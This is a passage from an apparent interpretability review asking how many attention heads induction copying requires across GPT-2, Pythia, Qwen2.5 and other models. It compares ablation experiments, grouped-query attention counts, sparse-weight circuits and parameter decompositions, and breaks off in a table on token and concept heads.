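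Ablating heads one at a time cannot always reveal a backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in the intact model, with the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when ablated. The difference appears only once the main heads are gone. For a set S of main heads, they therefore score every other head u by

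growth(u) = effect of ablating u after S − effect of ablating u alone

where the effect is the size of the change in the model's output. In the name task, ablating the three main heads together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together. The growth score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

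Gong and colleagues also distinguished self-repair from plain redundancy. They ablated the main heads while freezing the other heads they had found, so that these kept their outputs from the intact run. The right name's lead fell sharply. Merely redundant heads would have kept contributing as before, so these heads must change their outputs to compensate when they are not frozen.

Ablating two groups of heads together also gives a rough idea of how they are related. If this does more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each group separately, each group probably compensates when the other is removed. If it does less, the groups may be successive steps of one mechanism, since removing either step removes the same copying.

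### The thirty heads in GPT-2 small

Wang ran joint ablations on the community of 30 heads that accounts for 94.7% of GPT-2 small's copying from context. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by the same block. Wang replaced the output of each ablated head with its average over such prompts, then measured the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. This difference was 12.4 nats in the intact model. For comparison, Wang also ablated five random sets of heads for each test, with the same number of heads in each layer as the tested set.

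| Heads ablated | Number | Copying lost | Random heads, median | Random heads, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Main previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Previous-token head and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Removing the five heads with the highest induction scores eliminates most of the copying, but nearly 40% remains. Wang correctly concludes that the rest of the community contains redundant mechanisms, though the redundancy is clearest among the heads that support the top five.

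Judging by the weights, the main previous-token head is the strongest input to the keys of all five induction heads. Removing it alone reduces copying by only 1.9%, although in the textbook mechanism induction should fail without it. Removing the other 24 heads reduces copying by 13.5%, which is within the range for random heads. Removing all 25 reduces it by 72.9%, almost five times the sum of the separate effects. Most likely, some of the 24 also pass on the identity of the preceding token, so copying largely survives the removal of either source but not of both.

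The other 25 heads seem mostly to prepare inputs for the top five. Removing either group alone does substantial harm, which would not happen if each were a complete copy of the mechanism. The two separate effects add up to 133.7%, well above the 94.7% for removing the whole community. The 25 also do some of the same work as the five, because about 34 percentage points of the copying survive without the five and disappear when the 25 are removed too. Wang did not freeze the remaining heads, so it is unclear whether the 25 did this work before the five were removed or took it over afterwards.

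Wang left the rest of the network running, so the result doesn't show that the 30 heads are sufficient. The choice of average may also have slightly understated the damage, because all the prompts contained repeats.

Wang also tested the MLPs, ranking GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons by how strongly their outputs line up with what the five induction heads read. Ablating the top 100 reduced copying by 0.6%. Ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. So the MLPs support the induction heads, but through hundreds of neurons that each have very little effect. This test covers only neurons that feed the five heads, and the MLPs may contribute in other ways.

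### The same test in other models

Wang repeated the head ablations in five more models and identified each community from the model's weights. The top five were again the heads with the highest induction scores, though in three models one or two of them fell outside the community. The last column gives the median loss from ablating the same number of random heads outside the community.

| Model | Heads in community | Top five ablated | Community without them | Whole community | Heads outside it |
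|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |

The top five heads never account for all the copying, and in GPT-2 medium and large they account for almost none of it. That is hard to reconcile with a circuit of three to five heads, at least in these two models. Wang's explanation, that other heads compensate, is plausible. But Wang chose the top five by where they attend, and a head can attend to the right place without adding much to the prediction. Copying may also be unusually easy in this test, because a long repeated block gives heads more to match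 on than the single pair in the tests where Xu found circuits of 3 to 11 heads.

Some of the replications are weak. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads does almost as much damage as ablating the top five, and Wang treats this model as a caveat, not as evidence. Ablating the community in GPT-2 large raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so it breaks the model in general. Pythia-160M has a loss of 24.6 nats on the first block, while guessing evenly among all tokens would give about 11, so much of its apparent gain from repetition reflects how badly it handles random tokens.

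Pythia-2.8B is more informative, although its community is far too large to be a circuit in any useful sense. It covers 43% of the model's more than one thousand heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. But when Wang ablated 443 heads outside the community, about three quarters of the rest and over 40% of the total, copying fell by only 2.9%. This is strong evidence against the idea that induction needs nearly every head, though it leaves open how many of the 443 heads inside the community matter. Wang also removed most of the copying in several models by deleting two directions in the residual stream, so induction may have a shorter description than a long list of heads.

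### Counting heads that share keys and values

Venkatesh needed 22 and 28 ablations to remove 80% of the advantage from induction in two Pythia models, but only 2 to 6 in three Qwen2.5 models. This difference depends on how many heads each ablation removed, because Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values.

If a layer has h heads and n sets of keys and values, r = h/n heads share each set, and head i uses set ⌊i/r⌋, which is i/r rounded down. Zeroing the values in one set leaves all r heads that use it with nothing to copy.

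Venkatesh's ablations probably each removed several heads at once. Venkatesh writes that ablating one set of keys and values removes "an entire row of query heads simultaneously", and the results for the "Mary and John" task fit this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where each set serves six heads, the five most damaging heads are numbers 6 to 10 in the earliest layer, which all share a set. The top five also share a set in Qwen2.5-7B (numbers 1 to 5 in the earliest layer) and in Qwen2.5-0.5B (numbers 0 to 4 in the last layer). This pattern would be unlikely if each ablation had removed a single head.

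If the induction experiment used the same method, the number of heads it silenced depends on how many different sets the ablations hit.

| Model | Heads per set | Ablations for 80% damage | Heads silenced | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 2 | 7 to 14 | 2.1–4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 6 | 6 to 36 | 1.8–10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 6 | 7 to 42 | 0.9–5.4% |

The shares for Pythia are 5.7% and 2.7%. Induction is still more concentrated in Qwen2.5 towards the lower end of these ranges, but the families differ little or not at all towards the upper end.

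Venkatesh could reply that a bottleneck is useful even if many heads pass through it, because one intervention then disables them all. That helps someone switch induction off but not understand the mechanism, since the heads in a group can still attend to different things and each may need its own explanation.

Venkatesh acknowledges that separating the effect of grouped-query attention from the other differences between the families would require matched models trained with and without it. Venkatesh also reports no random ablations for the induction counts, so some of the damage from 22 or 28 ablations may be general harm to the model.

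### Ablating single heads in Qwen2.5-7B

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, provide a partial check, because they blocked the attention of individual heads in Qwen2.5-7B instead of zeroing shared values. They gave the model ten lists of 14 random letters. Each list except the last was followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the last list. The score is the probability that, after recalling one letter, the model goes on to the next letter in the list. They tested the base model and a version trained to follow instructions.

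| Heads ablated | Base, induction heads | Base, random heads | Instruct, induction heads | Instruct, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Ablating ten individual heads leaves most of the copying intact, whereas six of Venkatesh's ablations removed 80% of the advantage. Copying stops when between 25 and 50 of the model's 784 heads (3% to 6%) are ablated. This fits the upper estimate of 42 heads for Venkatesh's experiment fairly well, but it isn't proof, because the tasks differ. A list with worked examples gives the model much more information than a single repeated pair, so stopping induction on the list may take more ablations.

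The instruction-trained model behaves as we would expect if its induction heads are redundant. It loses nothing when ten induction heads are removed, loses very little when 25 are removed, and fails completely when 50 are removed. Removing 50 random heads makes no difference. Removing only one induction head at a time would have made it seem that none of them matter.

Bajaj and colleagues also ran a test in which one word from a list of 500 recurs at the end. Most of the models gave the right next word a very low probability even before ablation, but the base version of Gemma-2-9B gave it about 7%. That probability was still 5.3% after ablating 20 induction heads, but only 0.2% after ablating 30. Ablating 30 random heads also lowered it, to 2.2%, so general damage to the model probably caused some of the fall.

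The researchers describe the circuit as distributed, partly because ablating induction heads in only the upper or lower half of the layers did less damage than ablating the same number across the whole model. This shows that the heads lie at various depths. It is weak evidence about how many the model needs, because choosing 100 heads from only half the layers means including lower-scoring ones.

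The number of heads that induction needs may also vary with the task within a single model. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports that ablating three or more induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut the model's detection of patterns by 75% to 77%. Ablating three heads improved performance on some simpler tasks, so the ablation did not simply damage the model overall. On the letter lists, the base version of the same model still scored 0.75 after Bajaj and colleagues ablated ten induction heads, and the instruction-trained version scored 0.97. In Arditi's grid experiment, part of the gain remained even after 32 heads were ablated.

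### How training affects the number

The number of induction heads also depends on what else the model has available and on how it was trained. *Copy-Paste Language Models* gives the clearest example. Its models, which had 4 induction heads where ordinary ones had 13 to 15, have a dedicated copying module after the last layer. The module compares the current position with every earlier position and turns the resulting weights into probabilities for the tokens found there. The final prediction is a mixture

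p = (1 − λ) · p(ordinary) + λ · p(copied)

and the model learns how large λ should be at each position.

The module takes over only part of induction. To predict B after the second A, it has to find the earlier B, which it can do only if the vector at that position encodes that A came before it. The rest of the network must still pass that information forward.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, studied the difference between following the induction pattern and contributing to performance. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, either alone or mixed with short snippets for practising copying. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same or reverse order. Snippets were common early in training and were gradually phased out. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

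The researchers then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which is one head per layer in models this narrow. The table shows the change in performance on 19 simple tasks that the model had to learn from examples, such as capitalising a word. The number after the slash is the change from ablating random heads.

| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
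| With repeated snippets | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| With both kinds | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the models trained only on natural text the most. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few induction heads that the model relies on heavily, while the snippets produce more redundant ones. The results for the smallest and largest models support this, but those for the middle size are less clear. After subtracting the effect of removing random heads, the middle-sized model trained with repeated snippets lost 14.1 points, and the one trained on natural text lost 10.4. The random ablations are also noisy, and one improved performance by 17%, almost as large a change as any of the losses.

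Another explanation is that the models trained with snippets rely less on induction for these tasks. Ablating more heads would help decide between the explanations, because redundant heads should become important once enough of the others are gone. Every model kept more than three quarters of its performance, which fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that such tasks depend mainly on other heads. The study supports the claim that a high induction score doesn't make a head important, but it is weaker evidence about how many heads literal induction needs.

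Some training methods create similar heads by design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter model that grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers, after which the copies trained separately. Ten of the model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

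When Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of the heads with high induction scores, the grown model lost more of its ability to learn from context than a model trained at full depth from the start, even though the grown model has several versions of the same heads. Related heads offer little protection if an experiment removes them together. Testing whether they can stand in for one another would require ablating the ten descendants one at a time and then in increasingly large groups.

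## Whether the spread lies in the model or in the units used to describe it

Nearly all estimates so far are counts of attention heads, which are easy to count because the architecture defines them. But a head can do several unrelated jobs, as Luger and colleagues found, and several heads can share one job. We might therefore be able to isolate a behaviour in other units even if it looks distributed when we count heads.

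### One function in three heads

In superposition across heads, a layer performs more functions than it has heads by spreading each function over several heads. Suppose a layer has three heads and performs four functions, each of which raises the logit of a different kind of token. The correct token's logit must increase by at least 5 for that token to rank first.

| Function | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Total |
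|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Closing a quotation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Choosing a verb form | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Ending a line | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

All four functions work in the intact layer. Ablating any one head lowers induction's boost to 4, which is too little, and also breaks two of the other functions. So induction needs all three heads, and none of them is specific to it. If a large model shared hundreds of heads among its functions in this way, induction would look widely distributed and every ablation would seem to cause general damage.

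The rows of the table give a simpler description. If each function writes in its own direction, an experimenter can subtract the induction part from each head's output without changing the other three functions. Induction is then a single part spread across three heads, which, unlike redundant heads, cannot replace one another.

There is some evidence that real heads work like this. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, suggests that superposition might explain why models often have several induction heads, but those heads could also be redundant. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a more telling result from a small transformer, whose second-layer heads put only about 80% of their attention on the correct token. Making one head's attention more concentrated while leaving the other heads active often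 made performance worse. That would be surprising if the heads were independent copies, and it suggests that each head's imperfections are tuned to those of the others. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for better units. They trained a replacement for every attention layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, made of thousands of small units that can each write in only one direction. Only a few are active at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, with 64 active at a time. About a quarter of the learned units are spread over several of the original heads.

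One of these units performs induction only for the word "you", and two heads in the same layer of Pythia-160M share it almost equally. However, both were already recognisable as induction heads, so the new unit doesn't shorten the list of heads by much. He and colleagues also treat induction as an exception that a single head mostly implements. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) similarly reports that three heads each contributed substantially to a feature for questions starting with "Which", but that the induction feature did not depend on several heads.

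Describing the model in new units can even make induction look more spread out. An induction head has to copy whatever token it finds, so it must be able to write in many directions. A unit with one output direction cannot do this, so the replacement layers have separate induction units for "you", for last names, for abbreviations and for Italian text.

### Two directions that copying depends on

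Wang, whose ablation of 30 heads removed most of the copying in GPT-2 small, also looked for a compact description in the residual stream. The search starts from the weights. For a direction v and a matrix X through which a component reads from or writes to the stream, Wang measures

C²(X, v) = ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖²

where X has one row for each dimension of the stream and ‖X‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The value is high if the component uses v heavily compared with other directions. Wang adds this up over the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, together with the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The directions with the highest totals are the ones that the attention heads as a whole use most.

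Wang keeps the two of the top ten directions that carry the most information about position relative to token identity. Wang reasons that induction depends on position, and that deleting directions full of token content would harm every prediction. GPT-2 has a matrix of position vectors, so this choice can be made from the weights alone. The Pythia models don't have one, so Wang averages their activations at each position over 32 random sequences. In Pythia-160M, deleting the chosen pair removed 96% of the copying, compared with only 46% for the top two directions selected without the position criterion.

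To delete directions u and w, which are perpendicular and of length one, Wang replaces the stream x with

x − (u · x)u − (w · x)w

before every layer and before the final conversion to logits. The copying test is the same as in the head ablations. The table compares the chosen pair with the two dimensions of the stream that have the largest activations, and shows how much each deletion raised the loss on ordinary text.

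| Model | Copying lost, chosen pair | Rise in text loss (nats) | Copying lost, largest dimensions | Rise in text loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 57.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 71.2% | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | −19.0% | 1.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 83.5% | 6.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 36.5% | 8.4 |

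Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the copying and raised the text loss by no more than 0.2 nats. The chosen pair's effect is notable because the pair makes up only 2 of the 4,096 dimensions in Pythia-6.9B.

But the deletion damages much more than copying. Guessing evenly across the vocabulary gives a loss of about 11 nats, so a rise of 8 to 10 nats leaves the Pythia models with almost no ability to predict text. Even in GPT-2 small, the deletion raised the text loss three times as much as ablating the 30 heads did, while removing slightly less of the copying.

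General damage doesn't explain the whole effect, though. In GPT-2 large, deleting the largest dimensions hurt prediction of ordinary text more than deleting the chosen pair did, yet the model still copied well. In Pythia-6.9B, the two deletions hurt prediction about equally, while deleting the chosen pair removed more than twice as much copying. However, in Pythia-2.8B, deleting any of the non-random pairs that Wang tried removed at least 78% of copying. Loss on ordinary text is the only check on other abilities, and nobody has tested whether the model can still, for example, close brackets or recall facts after the deletion.

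Even if removing these two directions harmed only induction, that would show only that induction has a bottleneck. All copying may depend on information that passes through them, but heads and perhaps MLPs find the earlier A and fetch the B that followed it, and Wang left all of those running. The two directions also couldn't carry the whole behaviour, because the model must be able to output any of about 50,000 tokens and Wang chose directions that hold comparatively little information about which token is which. Deleting the other 4,094 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B would almost certainly stop induction as well.

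It isn't clear what the pair contributes. In GPT-2, a previous-token head probably needs position information from the stream to find the token one step back. Pythia's heads get relative positions from a rotation inside attention, so they should still be able to look one step back after the deletion. Wang also acknowledges that the weights show which components could communicate, not which ones do. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the size of a connection is a poor guide to its importance. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised loss by only about 0.01 nats, but helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size.

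### Models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training models that have less room to spread a function out. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to use many components for one concept.

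They gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a set of switches to keep or remove neurons, attention channels and connections to the residual stream. Anything removed was fixed at its average over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which is a probability of about 86% on the right answer. At any task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuits seem to be necessary as well as sufficient.

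None of the 20 tasks is a standard induction test, but one comes close. The code sets a variable named "current" to either a set or a string, and the model later has to choose between ".add" for sets and "+=" for strings. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the position of the value that follows it. A head in layer 6 then matches the later "current" with the stored name and retrieves the value's type. This is the two-head mechanism, except that the model outputs something that fits the earlier value instead of repeating it. The circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels in the two heads, but the researchers describe it as only partially interpretable.

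The variable has the same name in every prompt, so the task doesn't show that the heads can match arbitrary tokens. It may not require matching at all, because the two versions of a prompt differ only in the variable's initial value, and a circuit that detected a set anywhere in the code might also do well. Two other tasks involve copying a variable name, but the researchers didn't describe the circuits for those tasks.

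### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

A researcher who replicated this work in 2026 with models trained on simple stories also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the same procedure could find small circuits for things the model doesn't do. In one test the researcher paired male names with the next word "is" and female names with "when", which makes no sense in the sentences used. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she".

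Other circuits performed the task by a different mechanism from the original model. For example, one head in the original model attends strongly to the name to choose a pronoun. The pruned circuit had no query or key channels, so the head attended evenly to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded almost only to names. Some nodes also had different functions before and after pruning.

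The clearest evidence comes from sentences with two people, where the pronoun should refer to the first. The researcher pruned on examples in which the two had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. This shortcut gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender. The original model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences.

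These results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training. The researcher also set the removed nodes to zero, while OpenAI set them to their averages. Using averages might have produced circuits that were more faithful but much larger, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

The objection matters for induction because the two-head mechanism depends on attention. If a test has only two possible answers, a pruned circuit might copy the right one without matching the current token to its earlier occurrence. A fair test would need many different token pairs in the same input, so that a circuit that attends evenly to all tokens fails.

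### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

The interpretability company Goodfire tried to find better units in an ordinary model without retraining it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a decomposition of a model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. The researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. A piece can extend across all the heads in a layer. The researchers train the pieces to add up to the original weights, and train a second network to predict which ones the model needs at each position. It should be possible to remove the others in any combination, even one that an adversary chooses to do as much harm as possible. About 10,000 pieces are in use, and the model needs an average of 205 at each position.

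In the most relevant result, a query piece and a key piece in the second layer seem to produce previous-token attention across several heads. Both are active on more than 96% of tokens, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query pieces had little effect. The looking-back part of this step can therefore be described either as spread across several heads or as the interaction of a single pair of pieces.

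The information the heads bring back is less compact. The layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, but 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces. The heads also seem to read mostly different parts of the stream, which suggests that they carry different information about the previous token. The researchers consider this weak evidence. If the pattern holds in larger models, it would help explain why induction seems to draw on many previous-token heads.

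The query piece isn't used only in this step either. Paired with a different key piece, it directs attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, so removing it would affect more than induction.

Goodfire's researchers did not trace induction in this model. Earlier work by others found induction heads in a toy model with a related method. But Goodfire's method groups pieces into larger mechanisms only if they are active at the same position. In an induction head, the query acts at the second A and the key at the first B, so the method could fail to group them.

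They did trace a simpler prediction, the word "her" in "The princess lost her crown". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The smallest set of pieces they found that works with everything else removed has six pieces, and it raises the probability to 0.895. They then let an adversary restore any of the discarded pieces, fully or in part, and the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce "her" on their own, but they can't overcome the parts of the model that favour other words.

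A search for a set that could withstand the adversary found one with 150 pieces, and even with that set the probability fell to 0.443. The corresponding set for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the first set. A circuit that works for many sentences would presumably need more pieces than either set has.

The six pieces pass the sufficiency test for isolability. The adversarial test also requires that the circuit still explain the prediction when other parts of the model are active. That seems reasonable for an explanation of a working model, but it can be too strict because an adversary can exploit random interference between unrelated parts. The researchers don't know how much robustness to require.

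### The price of new units

If researchers may choose any units they like, isolating a small circuit is trivial. They could define everything the model does for induction as one unit, and the circuit would have a single part. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a more worrying example, in which someone designs a separate component for each input, which outputs whatever the model outputs on that input. Only one component is active at a time and the reconstruction is perfect, but the components form a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the model works. A short list of units is therefore informative only if the units also work on inputs they were not designed for, and the length of the description has to include the definitions of the units.

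Measured this way, the alternatives to heads add a lot to the description. The replacement layers in He et al. have eight times as many parameters as the attention layers they imitate, 18 million instead of 2.25 million per layer in Pythia-160M. Wang's two directions add almost nothing, but they don't describe a computation.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and their compactness seems to come from how they are trained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one in sparse models, but not in dense ones. A small induction circuit in a sparse model would therefore not show that ordinary models have one. OpenAI's researchers tried to connect the two kinds by training a sparse model to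 match a dense one layer by layer. When they changed a single channel for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. The method worked less well on their second example, and they did not try it on anything like induction.

Goodfire's decomposition applies to an ordinary model, but it loses accuracy. With all the pieces active, the loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the pieces that matter at each position, it rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the loss the original model had after 8% to 12% of its training. Stronger adversaries also break the decomposition completely, so some pieces labeled unimportant must matter in combination. The model is also small, with 67 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 small.

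A change of units could make it possible to isolate induction in a small circuit, but nobody has yet shown this in a large model. The best case so far is previous-token attention, where a single pair of pieces replaces a list of heads. Copying is harder, because a mechanism that works for any token has to carry enough information to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens. If each unit writes in only one direction, that step will probably always take many units, and whole heads may describe it better.

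## Whether induction is one behaviour or several

Induction may also look distributed because the word covers several behaviours. Researchers have described at least five variants, and each could have its own small circuit even if all the circuits together took up much of the model.

| Variant | Example |
|---|---|
| Strict copying | After "blip zorn … blip", predict "zorn" |
| Matching on several preceding tokens | After "New York Times … York Minster … New York", predict "Times" |
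| Choosing among conflicting continuations | After "San Antonio", "San Francisco" and a mention of the Alamo, complete "San" with "Antonio" |
| Copying whole words | After "the windowpane … the", retrieve all of "windowpane", not just its first token |
| Copying meaning | Given a list of French words that includes "chiens", write "dogs" in the matching English list |

These need not be five mechanisms, since the same heads could perform several of them.

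### Matching on more than one token

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in its sixth layer that seem redundant on the standard test. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* separates them by varying how many tokens match. On random tokens with a single match, one head put about 70% of its attention on the right continuation and the other less than 30%. With two or more matching tokens, the second head's share rose above 70%. In real text with a match of at least two tokens, the researchers then replaced one so that only one still matched. The second head's attention to the continuation fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the first head's was still 0.43.

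Some heads that appear to be spares may therefore do different jobs. But they could differ only in degree, since some heads in Redwood's two-layer model sometimes matched on one token and sometimes on more. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a single two-layer induction circuit can blend matches of several lengths. The larger its attention weights, the more the longest match dominates.

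Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found the same tendency in Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, as it read passages from four novels. When a single token matched, 107 heads gave the continuation at least three times their usual attention for that distance, and 101 of them gave it clearly more when the match was longer. One head gave 21 times its usual attention after a one-token match and 176 times after a two-token match. Since induction heads in this model normally prefer longer matches, there is little reason to look for a separate circuit.

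### Choosing among earlier continuations

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* tests whether induction heads can learn which earlier match to use. The researchers arranged eight random tokens into four differently ordered blocks and repeated each block eight times in a shuffled sequence. The same token can therefore have different successors, as when "c" is followed by "a" in the block "b c a" but by "b" in the block "c b a". To predict well, the model has to identify which block it is in. In a harder version, the blocks themselves form larger repeating blocks.

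Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence. In each model, some induction heads were adaptive, meaning they learned over the course of the sequence to attend to successors from the right kind of block. Others were static and attended to successors from any block. The adaptive heads were in later layers than the static ones.

The ablation that left the two smaller models at chance, but not the largest one, removed adaptive and static heads together, so it doesn't show that the adaptive heads form a separate circuit. The largest model must have another way to predict the sequences, or induction heads that the screening test missed.

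The researchers trained simple classifiers on each head's output to find out how the adaptive heads pick the right block. For some heads, the classifiers detected with over 90% accuracy whether the current block had the same order as the one before. One of these heads, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looks like an ordinary previous-token head. After the researchers ablated it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token but lost almost all of its preference for the right block.

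This is surprising, because in the two-head mechanism an induction head can't find successors without a previous-token head. One explanation is that other heads also supply the preceding token, as they seem to in GPT-2 small, while this head passes on information from further back. The researchers propose that a chain of previous-token heads could carry that information, each moving it one step further. Choosing a continuation would then use the same two-head mechanism, with more information in the queries and keys. It would need extra heads in earlier layers, but not a second kind of induction.

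The researchers also tried 16 English prompts, such as the one about San Antonio, with the options in both orders. Adaptive heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to the correct option, and static heads showed no preference. This is weaker evidence, because the model could answer many of the prompts from general knowledge, such as the fact that the Alamo is in San Antonio, and attention alone doesn't show that the prediction depends on these heads.

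Oskin's results suggest that heads select among earlier occurrences in a similar way in ordinary prose. Oskin selected 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, then predicted the token that followed the occurrence they attended to. Adding this rule to a simple predictor based on word statistics raised its agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Always using the latest occurrence added only 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule that used the text alone added about 1 point.

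The heads sometimes selected the right occurrence when the longest match was wrong. In about four fifths of these cases, the occurrence they selected shared no preceding token with the current passage. For example, they completed "said the" with "sergeant", from "said my convict to the sergeant" hundreds of tokens earlier. So the heads seem to select by content as well as by literal overlap, although Oskin did not ablate them to check whether the model relies on their selections.

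### Token heads and concept heads

The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and argue that models copy text by two routes, one for individual tokens and one for whole words or concepts.

To find the heads for each route, they wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens is followed by a word such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The random string then appears again, so the model can predict that "w" comes next. In a corrupted version, they replaced everything before the second string with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then took one head's output at the end of the second string in the intact run and inserted it into the corrupted run. The head's concept score is

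P("ax" with the head's output restored) − P("ax" in the corrupted run)

averaged over 1,024 names and terms. The probability of "ax" is measured one position later, after the model has received "w". A head that copies only the next token should help with "w" but not with "ax", so a high score suggests that the head carries the whole word. For the token score, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the very next token.

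Few heads ranked near the top of both lists. Feucht and colleagues also measured how much heads raised the probability of the second token in a random string. The largest effects were at most a third the size of those for real words, so the concept heads don't simply copy several tokens at a time. The two groups also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to "window", while its concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

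The effects of single heads are tiny. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, and that was about ten times as much as the next head. The ablations are therefore more convincing than the scores. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and the beginning of a matching second list, then replaced the outputs of the top heads of one kind with their averages over ordinary text. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

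| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
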